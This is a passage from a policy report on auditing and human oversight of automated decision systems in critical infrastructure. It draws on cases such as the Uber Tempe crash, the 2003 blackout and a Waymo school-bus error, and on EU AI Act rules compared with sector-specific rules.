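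Companies also worry about trade secrets. A Waymo spokesperson said in a 2023 Verge article that developers typically share full safety cases with regulators but not the public, because they often contain "sensitive and business-critical information". This is a fair reason not to publish source code or detailed designs, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or hiding the audit's scope and conclusions. The American nuclear regulator routinely publishes its inspection reports and withholds only the parts that would reveal commercial secrets.

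The most serious objection is that audits turn into checks of paperwork. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", and asked for an assessment by the agency or by independent experts. Independent assessment may not be enough, since the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser and was still full of errors. Auditors who have to repeat tests, open raw recordings and talk to engineers are less likely to miss such errors than auditors who only read documents. Nobody has yet shown by experiment that such audits prevent injuries from automated systems, so the case for them depends on the Gujarat results and on failures like PIP's that better access would probably have exposed.

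### The least an audit should include

For any automated decision system that could kill someone, an audit should take place before wide release and again after major changes. Where the system could kill many people, or relies on machine learning for a decision that no independent safeguard can correct, the auditors should come from another organisation. At a minimum:

- A regulator assigns the auditor, or at least approves the choice, and sets the fee. The auditor does no other paid work for the developer.
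- The auditor sets the scope and can examine raw data, test records and staff without notice.
- The auditor repeats a random sample of the developer's tests and adds some that the developer has not seen.
- Someone outside the company can block a release until the developer has resolved the serious findings, and the auditor checks the repairs directly.
- The public can read who did the audit, who paid, what it covered and left out, what it found, and which findings remain open.
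- After a serious injury, the operator gives the regulator the complete recording within a day.

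## What human oversight requires

Between audits, many operators rely on a person to catch a system's bad decisions as they happen. This person may be a safety driver in a test car, a doctor who reads X-rays with the help of software, or an engineer in a grid control room. Human oversight means that this person can notice, understand and correct the system's decision in time.

To oversee an automated system effectively, a person must see the relevant facts, including whether the system is still running properly, and understand them well enough to tell a wrong decision from one that is merely surprising. They also need enough time to act and the authority to do so, which means a control that overrides the system and an employer who won't punish them for using it. They must also stay in practice, because few people can do something well in an emergency if they haven't done it for a year.

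### How much a person adds

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in a share e of its decisions. Let d be the chance that the overseer notices an error, q the chance that someone who has noticed it acts in time, and c the chance that a timely action is the right one. The overseer then corrects a share d·q·c of the errors. But people also interfere with decisions that were correct. If an overseer turns a correct decision into a harmful one with probability w, the share of decisions that end badly is:

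e · (1 − d·q·c) + (1 − e) · w

In an invented example, a system makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 decisions. If d is 0.9, q is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the overseer corrects about 65 percent of the errors, leaving about 3.5. If the overseer also spoils one correct decision in 10,000, the total is about 4.5, less than half the original 10. If the overseer spoils one in 1,000, the total is about 13.5, and the system was safer without the overseer. The break-even point is about one spoiled decision in 1,500.

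As the system becomes more reliable, an overseer can spoil fewer correct decisions before doing more harm than good. If the system makes one dangerous error in a million decisions, even one spoiled decision in a million is too many for the same overseer. It therefore makes sense to limit what an overseer of a very reliable system can do, for example by letting the person stop a car but not send it forward when the system has decided against it.

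A weakness in one factor also limits the benefit of improving the others. A perfect alarm raises d to 1, but if the person can act in time in only one case in ten, at least 90 percent of the errors still get through.

### Time available and time needed

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, says a nuclear plant should be able to cope for about 30 minutes after a fault without anyone having to act. If a fault needs a response sooner than that, safety systems should start automatically. International guidance suggests allowing 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

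ONR bases the 30-minute rule on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. The rule does not come from measurements of how fast operators work. Even if a crew is ready to act 12 minutes after an alarm sounds, the designers may not count on any action before minute 30. If the action takes 8 minutes, they can assume that the crew finishes at minute 38. That is acceptable if the safety system has to be working by minute 45. If it has to be working by minute 35, the designers should make it automatic, even though a real crew would probably have finished by minute 20.

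Operators may start a safety system by hand during the first half hour, but the design should prevent them from switching off or cutting back a system that is responding correctly, as operators did at Three Mile Island. The guide allows exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver is already controlling the load, gets a clear warning, and only has to stop.

Drivers of automated cars have far less than half an hour to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency ahead. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, during which a real car would have travelled 800 metres.

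Drivers take back control from automation faster when a hazard is urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of which involved an urgent hazard, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. But a driver who has grabbed the wheel doesn't necessarily understand what is happening yet. The average is also the wrong basis for a design, because slower drivers are more likely to crash. The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a request before the car begins to stop by itself. This is sensible because the car stops even if the driver never responds.

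In the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots without such a fallback. Its analysis assumed that they would react to an MCAS-type fault within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

In control rooms, the number of alarms often matters more than the speed of any one response. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Industry guidance written afterwards recommends no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. Hospitals also have too many alarms, though they arrive more slowly. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted alarms in the intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital and found 187 audible ones per bed per day. Of the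 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false. A nurse who ignores most of these alarms is behaving reasonably but will eventually ignore a real one.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who automate a task because they consider people unreliable still rely on a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. That person is also left with whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Bainbridge also pointed out that people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

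People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. If overseers behave in the same way, then when a system improves from one error in ten decisions to one in 100, the number of errors they miss falls only about fivefold, not tenfold. A value of d that a company measured on an early, less accurate version would then be too high for a later one.

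On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. According to the federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path.

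The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second after such a detection, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the software was not designed to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

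Two to four seconds is little time to react, even for an attentive operator. Many of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have been too late, although Uber's operators were supposed to be readier, with their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake. Uber had also made its operators less likely to pay attention. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, who had to both watch the road and use a tablet. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The operator in the crash had driven the route in automated mode 73 times.

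Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the accident, that braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so their results are somewhat optimistic. Still, Uber had given up an automatic safeguard and was relying on a bored operator instead. When it resumed testing, it kept the Volvo braking on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed a camera that sends an alert when the operator driving looks away for several seconds.

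### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, operators were at their desks in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, but a programming error had stalled their alarm program. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the operators received no new alarms after 2:14 p.m. and took about an hour and a half to suspect a fault in the program.

During that time, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know about the lines and "took no action". ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reported that they realized what had happened at 3:41 p.m., when the control room lights flickered. The grid began to collapse about half an hour later. The American and Canadian investigators' final report, *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United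 States and Canada* (2004), estimated that about 50 million people were in the affected area.

The operators had the authority to cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, and investigators later concluded that doing so in time could have prevented the blackout. They also had more time than most overseers get. But neither the authority nor the time helped, because d was close to zero for an hour and a half.

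NERC faulted the operators for failing to notice that the alarms had stopped. This criticism is partly fair, because people at neighbouring companies were phoning them with signs of trouble. But an alarm screen with nothing new on it looks much the same whether the grid is calm or the program has crashed. A cheap remedy is to send a harmless test signal through the alarm system every few minutes and have a separate device sound a buzzer if the signal doesn't arrive. With a five-minute interval, the operators would have known by about 2:20 that the alarms had stopped.

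### Agreeing with the machine

An overseer who has the right information and plenty of time can also accept a wrong answer because the software proposed it, which is called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists they came from an AI system. The first ten X-rays had correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 had wrong suggestions.

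The first two columns of figures below are from the experiment. The last is calculated from them with the oversight formula.

| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent | 38 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent | 36 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent | 29 percent |

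Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong in 30 percent of the 40 cases. Only the most experienced group did better, and only slightly. They corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected about 18 percent of the right ones, and there were many more right ones to reject. At the same rates, their checking would have made the results worse if fewer than about 28 percent of the suggestions had been wrong.

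These results are less damning than they sound, because a wrong answer could be a single step from the right one on the scale, which often makes little difference to the patient. The radiologists also knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Still, the large drop between the two columns is hard to explain without automation bias. Experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

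### Losing the skill

People who let software do part of their work may get worse at doing it alone. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced software for finding growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

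This result falls short of proving that AI makes doctors less skilled, though many news reports presented it as proof. Patients were not assigned at random, so those examined without the software after its introduction may have had fewer growths to find. The clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved a few months earlier, before they had the software. A change in patients or workload explains that drop more easily than a loss of skill does.

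Loss of skill is likely enough to plan for. Bainbridge expected it in process control operators, and airlines worry about it in pilots who rarely fly by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. The remaining staff would then get less practice, and the interventions left to them would be unusual.

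### The school bus in Austin

Remote helpers oversee Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond only when a car requests help and do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

On 12 January 2026, an empty self-driving car in Austin passed a stopped school bus because a remote helper gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car approached from the opposite direction at about 7:55 on a clear morning, while children were boarding. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the helper, in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the helper answered no. Six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, five of them with human drivers.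 Nobody was hurt.

The software decided correctly, and the person overseeing it replaced its decision with a wrong one. In the formula, this error counts toward w, the term that people tend to leave out when they propose a human check.

The reason the helper answered no is not publicly known. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on answers from seven companies, asks whether the helper had an American driving licence and whether the picture was out of date. Neither explanation seems likely. Half of Waymo's helpers work abroad with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus was signalling for much longer. Such a delay would matter more for somebody steering the car remotely, as Tesla's helpers can at up to 10 miles an hour.

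More likely, the arrangement made a mistake easy. A helper who hasn't been following the car has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds and give a one-word answer. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help because its own assessment is uncertain, so it often has no good grounds for rejecting the answer. Waymo could keep the car where it is after a yes, but require a no to be confirmed by a second helper or by the car's cameras no longer detecting a stop arm. If each helper wrongly says no once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both will do so once in 10,000. The real error rate would be higher because they would be looking at the same pictures, but confirmation would add only a few seconds of waiting.

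Workload could also have played a part, though outsiders can't check this. Waymo's numbers work out at about 43 cars per helper, but none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its cars ask for help. The frequency matters because waiting times rise steeply as people get busier. If requests reach one helper at random and take varying times to answer, a standard approximation is:

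average wait = average time per request × u / (1 − u)

Here, u is the share of time the helper is busy. With half a minute per request, the average wait is 30 seconds for a helper who is busy half the time, two minutes at 80 percent, and four and a half minutes at 90 percent. Waits are shorter when a team shares its requests, but they still rise sharply as the team nears its limit. A helper with a growing queue has a reason to answer quickly instead of carefully.

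### Where oversight works

On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit sent bad data to the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean, and the computers pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled it up, dealt with a second dive a few minutes later, and landed safely in Western Australia. More than 100 people were injured, but all 315 survived. The error was obvious, and the pilots had 37,000 feet in which to recover and years of experience flying by hand. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed were also trained pilots, but they were much closer to the ground, faced several confusing alarms at once, and had to counter software that kept pushing the nose down.

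The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their breast X-rays read with or without software that sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. In the software group, one radiologist read each low-risk X-ray, two read each high-risk one, and radiologists decided whom to call back. Two radiologists read each X-ray in the other group, as usual. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about as common in both groups, and radiologists using the software had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

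The trial had no group that relied on software alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' judgment added. But it shows that people and software can do well together in ordinary clinics, despite the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found in their experiment. The Swedish system used the software to direct radiologists' attention to the images that most needed it, and still left them plenty of cancers to find, so they stayed in practice.

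Remote helpers can also be useful when there is no hurry. After a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child, who reported minor injuries, a helper in the same Michigan town called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. No helper could have prevented the collision, because the car had to brake at once. It makes sense to give people tasks like calling an ambulance or deciding whether to suspend a service, and to leave decisions that must be made within a second to brakes, relays and automatic monitors.

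### Article 14 and the question of blame

The best-known legal duty of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which did not yet apply in late 2026. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
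- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Oversight measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

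The list covers most of the conditions for oversight, which is more than many laws do, but it describes what people should be able to do without requiring anyone to measure whether they do it. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues could have met most of its requirements on paper. Knowing about automation bias also does not prevent it. A stop button is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in, which a power grid does not have.

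Some critics think rules requiring human oversight do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the crumple zone of a car takes the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software because a human is nominally in charge.

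Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the fatal crash of its self-driving test car in Tempe, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule against using a phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Punishing the operator did nothing to keep later operators attentive, whereas a second person in the car and a camera might.

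Green would keep human oversight, but would require an organisation that relies on it to show first that it works. This is the right answer to the objection. A developer who claims that a person will catch a dangerous error is treating that person as a safeguard, and should have to test that safeguard like a brake or a relay. If the test shows that people catch one error in five, the developer can still employ them, but has to add other safeguards for the errors they miss.

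### What to require before counting on a person

A safety case should give no credit for human oversight until the developer has measured how well it works. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it. A hospital or a robotaxi company can plant simulated errors in the same way, as long as the system removes them before they can affect anyone. The developer should test ordinary staff, including at the end of a night shift, and plant the errors rarely enough that nobody expects them. If staff handle 30 planted errors in a row correctly and in time, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that they fail in at most about 10 percent of cases. The developer should also count how often staff overrule correct decisions.

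Developers should compare the time available with the slowest responses in these tests, not the average. Where people could be too late, the safety function has to be automatic. The nuclear industry's 30 minutes would be too long for a crane driver or a bedside nurse, but its principle of counting on early human action only with specific evidence for it suits every setting.

Each operator also needs a workload limit, such as a maximum number of alarms in ten minutes or a maximum share of time that a helper may be busy, and a plan for reaching it. For example, a robotaxi company could take cars out of service in an orderly way before its helpers fall behind. Staff also need regular practice at the tasks they may have to take over, on simulators for rare emergencies and on real work where this is safe. A clinic could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without software and track how many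 adenomas they find.

The system must have a safe action to take when no overseer responds, or when the response is wrong. A single overseer should be able to make the system more cautious, but an instruction to ignore a detected danger should need a second confirmation. Where caution itself can do harm, as with a ventilator or a grid, the hazard analysis must establish which action needs that confirmation.

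## Common rules or separate rules for each sector

A company's industry largely determines whether it has to test its human overseers or let outsiders examine its safety case. The owner of an American reactor works under federal inspectors with offices at the plant, while a robotaxi company needs no federal approval for its driving software. Yet the software in both can fail for the same reasons, so some engineers and lawmakers want common rules. Others object that a rule broad enough to cover both a reactor and an insulin pump would be too vague to protect anyone.

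### One general standard and its descendants

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote IEC 61508, the standard with the four safety integrity levels, for any industry that relies on electronics for safety. Committees have adapted it for particular fields, including cars (ISO 26262), chemical plants (IEC 61511) and machinery (IEC 62061). Nuclear plants, grids and hospitals rely mainly on other standards. Nuclear engineers use IEC 60880 for their most critical software, makers of medical devices use ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software, and American grid operators follow NERC's reliability standards.

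The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but only for correcting faults during operation. Engineers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it to the assessor. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, treated the entry as a near-ban, explaining that AI makes it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable. That reading overstates the restriction, but the practical effect may be much the same because the standard offers no method for justifying a neural network.

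Four newer documents deal with AI directly, and none of them is a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can check Class I with existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has adequate methods for Class III. A decision tree with a dozen branches might belong in Class I, and a pedestrian detector in Class II at best. TR 5469 was still current in August 2026, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements.

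Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. BSI, Britain's standards body, says the existing general standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use the new requirements together with the functional safety standards that already apply to them. TS 22440 was still a draft in spring 2026. The comment period for Part 3, which contains worked examples and shares the 2024 report's title, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April. A committee normally has to agree on a final draft after that.

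The car industry already has its own AI specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, came out in December 2024 and covers topics such as training data and system architecture. It is provisional, and ISO must eventually turn it into a full standard or withdraw it. The nuclear industry is further behind. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), or TR 63468, proposes a structure for a future series of nuclear AI standards and recommends a working group to coordinate them. The German edition, DIN's *Nuclear facilities* (2025), still used the 2023 text.

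Sovrano and Masetti expected IEC 61508 to become an official European standard or be replaced by 2024. They thought this would probably open critical infrastructure to AI. The change has been delayed, which is a practical reason not to make every industry depend on one general document.

### The rules in four settings

This table gives the main legal duties in late 2026. It simplifies a great deal, especially where EU countries or American states differ.

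| Setting | Approval before use | Testing | Outside examiner | Human oversight | AI-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, US | Federal licence, plus approval of some later changes | Safety equipment, before start-up and at set intervals | Federal inspectors | Licensed operators at the controls | None |
| Nuclear plant, EU | National licence | National regulator decides | National regulator | National rules on staffing and training | AI Act, for safety components in electricity supply, from December 2027 |
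| Grid, US | None for most control software | Protection equipment, at set intervals | NERC and its regional bodies | Certified control-room operators | None (voluntary guidance only) |
| Grid, EU | Grid operator's permission to connect a generator | Tests and simulations of new generators | Grid operator and national regulator | Trained and certified operators | AI Act, for safety components, from December 2027 |
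| Medical device, US | FDA clearance or approval for most riskier devices | Comparison with a device already on sale, or clinical evidence | FDA inspectors | No general duty | Optional change control plans |
| Medical device, EU | Notified body's certificate for riskier devices | Clinical evaluation | Notified body | Article 14 of the AI Act, from August 2028 | AI Act, for devices that need a notified body, from August 2028 |
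| Driverless car, US | No federal approval, but permits in some states | No federal test of driving decisions | None under federal law | No federal duty, but some states require a remote link | Federal crash reporting |
| Driverless car, EU | Type approval | Simulation, track and road tests | Approval authority, usually with a test laboratory | Depends on the approved design | Vehicle law on automated driving |

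In the United States, checks on automated systems before use are weakest for grids and cars. A utility could let a learned program adjust equipment without anyone outside the company examining the program first. NERC's standards would still apply to the results, but an auditor might not find a violation until after a disturbance.

The United States has moved away from general AI rules. In 2023, a Biden administration executive order directed the agency responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess AI risks in that sector, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The National Academies committee reports that President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

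### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU chose a general law, the AI Act, and linked it to existing sector laws. An AI system that affects physical safety can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. An insulin pump whose algorithm learns from data is a likely example. A system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

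The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The Act does not specify how many missed pedestrians or late alarms are acceptable.

Annex I of the EU AI Act divides regulated products into two groups. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes or revises the sector's technical rules, so carmakers get their AI duties through vehicle law.

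An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of this, according to the National Law Review. It moved the duties for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market by then generally stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows a later deadline of 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private grid company that buys a learned protection system in mid-2027 could run it for many years outside the high-risk rules. The exemption also gives the system's maker a reason to avoid significant changes, including useful ones.

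The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the term should cover only AI that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. This is reasonable, since a program that schedules staff breaks doesn't need a safety assessment. But the original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, a gas detector's software would qualify, while a dispatch program that keeps the whole grid in balance might not, even though a hazard analysis would probably rank the dispatch program higher.

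Lawmakers keep adjusting the boundary between common and sector rules, partly because of problems like the one with machinery. Under the original Act, a manufacturer might have needed one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the machine containing it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the amendment moved machinery to Section B to avoid this. The Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

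Products still in Section A may also get some relief. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product's own law already protects people at least as well. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Council of the EU says the aim is to reduce paperwork and duplication. Comparing levels of protection is a sensible test in principle, but someone has to judge whether, for instance, a medical device rule about software quality protects people as well as an AI rule about training data. Even if the two rules shared most of their wording, an inspector might examine different things under each.

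### Advice for every operator of physical equipment

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published common guidance for any operator whose computers control physical equipment, from power companies to waterworks. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it with that equipment, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

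The more specific advice is that operators should test AI away from the live system first, and then on realistic equipment that is not in service. They should set performance limits below which control returns to conventional automation, and be able to switch off vendors' built-in AI features. They should prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that let an AI system access the network from outside.

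The guidance leaves each operator to set its own limits. It notes that timing requirements vary significantly by sector, and that each sector has its own safety states and procedures. It also warns that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing. Nine agencies could therefore agree on which decisions an operator should make, but not on the right decision for a turbine or a water pump. The guidance is also voluntary, so it does not require operators to set any limits.

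Pendleton and colleagues made a more urgent case in a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They call on federal and state governments, companies and other organisations to reduce the risks of AI across all critical infrastructure, using practices already established for new technology. They want action now, before operators depend on AI so heavily that changing course becomes too expensive. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

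They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. The grid increasingly uses AI, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. After a blackout, a power company might rely on a model in a distant data centre to plan how to restore supply, and find that the data centre, or the network connecting it, has lost power too. Separate electricity and telecommunications regulators would each notice only half of this dependency.

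### The argument for common rules

Learned components make similar mistakes in very different applications. A chest X-ray network relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the picture, an animal classifier on snow in the background, and Epic's sepsis model on doctors' orders for antibiotics. None of these clues was reliable elsewhere. An engineer who knows about one of these cases has good reason to look for the same fault in a grid controller.

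Industries also increasingly buy from the same suppliers. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks on the same day. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the British government's AI Security Institute, lists risks that include dependence on a few vendors and failures that spread between connected systems. It adds that there is no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of such infrastructure.

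Separate reporting makes a shared fault harder to find. In an invented example, four sectors use the same model, a fault in it causes an average of one reported incident a year in each, and a regulator investigates after three similar reports in a year. If incidents occur independently, each regulator has about an 8 percent chance of receiving three reports in a year, and there is about a 28 percent chance that at least one of the four will. A body that received the reports from all four sectors would get an average of four a year and have a 76 percent chance of getting at least three. Reports would have to name the model and its version, because otherwise the body would be counting unrelated incidents.

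Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a study in which security chiefs from defence, energy, health, finance and information technology reported nearly identical problems with AI. They had no common vocabulary, so agencies and vendors classified the same system differently, and they had no way to find out how many sectors depended on the same models. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because AI tools did the comparison, and software that looks for common themes will usually find some. The study is also about security, which only partly overlaps with safety. Still, a regulator could check that no count of shared models exists, and no single company could produce one.

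Advocates of common rules also argue that industries are poor at learning from one another. After the explosion at Milford Haven in 1994, engineers wrote guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. Twenty years later, a San Francisco hospital's intensive care units still had far too many alarms. But engineers can also fail to learn from others in their own industry. Large groups of solar inverters disconnected together in California in 2016 and 2017, and in 2025 groups of Spanish generators disconnected together when the voltage rose. The engineers in both places worked on electricity grids and had access to NERC's public reports. Common rules would not have solved that problem unless they also required someone to read the reports and check their own equipment.

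### The argument for separate rules

A rule that protects people in one setting can endanger them in another. Suppose a general rule required every system to shut down within one second of detecting a fault. One second would be far too slow for a relay clearing a short circuit. In other sectors, the shutdown itself would be dangerous. A car might stop on a railway crossing, a ventilator would stop breathing for its patient, and shutting down a grid would black out a country. Lawmakers could instead require systems to "enter a safe state in good time", which would suit every sector but would give inspectors nothing to measure.

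Like safe states, the evidence for safety differs between sectors. Engineers can simulate demands on a reactor's protection system. A hospital can run a silent trial or randomly assign patients, but nobody can do this with a national grid. Car companies need data from millions of miles of driving. If a general law required a clinical trial or a fixed number of test hours, some industries could not comply and others would comply far too easily.

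Sector regulators also know things that a general AI authority would take years to learn. An expert in neural networks would not necessarily know why a boiler's level gauge can mislead, or why disconnecting one generator can endanger its neighbours. Moving these regulators' duties to a new authority would waste that knowledge, while adding the authority without moving them would create the duplication that the EU has been trying to remove. The new authority would also have to hire from the same small pool of experts, and Clinton's study found that there are already too few competent independent assessors.

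However, regulators who know an industry well can become too sympathetic to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let Davis-Besse keep running partly out of concern for its owner's costs, and the FAA's certification engineers didn't learn of a crucial change to MCAS. Sector regulators' expertise is a good reason to let them decide technical questions, but outsiders should still review their work.

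Industry wants a mixture. The security chiefs in all five of Clinton's groups preferred incentives graded by risk to uniform mandates, unsurprisingly, since they would have to obey the mandates. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the British trade association techUK asks regulators to publish shared expectations across sectors and clearer ones for each sector and use. It also suggests letting suppliers reuse evidence from one customer to the next, to save money and avoid repeated work.

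### What transfers between sectors

An engineer can learn methods of analysis in one industry and use them in another. The same four questions about unsafe commands apply to an insulin pump and a grid battery, and the rule of three applies to both patients and relay tests.

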